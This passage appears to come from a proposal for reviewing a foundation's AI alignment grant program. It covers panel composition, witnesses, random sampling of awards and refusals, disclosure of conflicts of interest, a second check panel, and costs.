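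Adding specialists would reduce the risk that the panel misunderstands the work, but if five of the nine members came from the field, they could approve the program without persuading anyone else. The plan therefore includes only three specialists and accepts the risk of misunderstanding, because the foundation can see misunderstandings in the report and respond to them. If all three specialists rate a project highly and the outsiders don't, the report should give both ratings.

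#### Witnesses without votes

The panel also hears from about eight insiders: the program officer, two grantees, two rejected applicants, two safety researchers at AI companies and one known critic of the whole field. They answer the same written questions, reply to one another's answers, and leave before the panel deliberates.

Witnesses supply some of the expertise the panel lacks, and a few will know whether any company has used a method the program funded. Their testimony matters more in alignment than in most fields because a few companies hold much of the evidence about whether a method works on the strongest models.

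Those companies limit what their employees can say. The panel should therefore do as the embedded evaluators did and list each important question that a witness couldn't answer, and why. If a witness says that her company uses a method but can't show how well it works, the report should count that as adoption, not as evidence of success.

The main risk is still that a persuasive witness effectively decides the verdict, and many alignment insiders have spent years explaining their ideas to outsiders. The foundation therefore publishes the witnesses' written answers. This makes witnesses more cautious, so they will leave out some of what they would have said in private.

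#### The sample

The chair draws 40 of the 60 awards and 40 of the 180 refusals at random. Two of the six outsiders read each file, or about 27 files per person. The technical readers then closely study 20 of the 40 awards, also chosen at random. The foundation can nominate a few more projects it is proud of, which the panel reports separately.

An alignment program can easily end up funding only one school of thought, so reviewing the proposals it declined is particularly important. If it declined most proposals from people who doubted its preferred approach, the awards will look coherent and each refusal will look reasonable on its own.

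Reading refused proposals takes time, and the panel needs permission to show them to outsiders. Applicants may object more strongly than the foundation expects, because they sent their ideas to a funder, and in a field this small a panel member could be a competitor. Some proposals may also describe ways to make AI systems behave dangerously. For both reasons, the alignment researchers see a refused proposal only when the outsiders can't judge a disputed decision without help. The chair then sends it to the specialist least likely to compete with the applicant. That person will often know less about the topic, so the panel will miss some bad refusals that a direct competitor would have spotted.

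#### A public table of ties

The foundation publishes every member's ties to the program before the panel meets. The entries for the three specialists might look like this:

| Specialist | Money | People | Plans to apply within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Owns shares in an AI company | Recent paper with two grantees; shares an office building with six | Yes |
| AI control | Works for a nonprofit that the foundation supports through another program | Former adviser of one grantee | Yes |
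| Theory | None | The foundation refused her application three years ago | No |

The first specialist doesn't read the projects of his two co-authors, and the second doesn't read her former student's. Both disclose their other ties and keep reviewing. The table includes stock because early employees of AI companies may own stock worth far more than any grant, and it includes shared offices because the usual forms would miss them.

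The foundation will lose some good candidates who refuse to publish this much. A hostile reader can use the table to dismiss any finding he dislikes, since every specialist has something in it. Readers also can't tell from a list of ties how far to discount an opinion. The theorist, for example, has the shortest entry, but she may resent the refusal more than the others value their friendships.

The foundation should publish the table anyway, because critics in such a connected field will probably find the ties on their own. Readers can then compare each specialist's ties with the projects he or she assessed. To protect privacy, the table can show how many close friends a member has among the grantees without naming them.

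#### A second panel for a tenth of the files

A different person, such as a member of another foundation's board, appoints a second panel made up of an alignment researcher, a machine learning researcher and a grants manager. They review eight of the eighty files (four awards and four refusals) without seeing the first panel's conclusions. They also repeat the technical reading of the four funded projects.

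Comparing the two panels shows how much the findings depend on who read the files. Before either panel starts, the foundation decides that if the panels disagree about three or more of the eight files, the second panel will read another sixteen, and the main report will describe its findings on the foundation's decisions as provisional.

Eight files are too few to measure agreement precisely. If the panels agreed on six of the eight, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to more than 90%. The rule is more useful as a warning of serious disagreement. If the two panels would disagree on about 10% of all the files, there is only a 4% chance that they disagree on three or more of the eight. If they would disagree on about 40%, the chance is 68%, so the rule would miss almost a third of such cases.

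Agreement between the panels would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because both alignment researchers probably read the same papers and know the same people, so they could easily make the same mistake. The foundation could look for a second panel abroad, but that might not help, since a researcher in London may have worked in Berkeley the year before.

#### What the plan costs

With a three-day meeting, witness statements and drafting, the first panel needs about 760 hours and the second about 80, assuming that a file takes an hour to read and a funded project takes five hours to study closely. At $200 an hour, the two panels cost $168,000, or 0.6% of the program's spending, before travel and staff time.

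The specialists' time may be harder to spare than the money. The four alignment researchers would spend about 330 hours on the review in total, roughly eight weeks of one person's work. Someone who thinks the field is short of both people and time could argue that they should spend those weeks on research. The review would take five and a half hours of specialists' time per grant, which seems modest if the results influence how the foundation spends its next $30 million. If the foundation has already decided to renew the program whatever the panel finds, it should not ask the researchers to take part.
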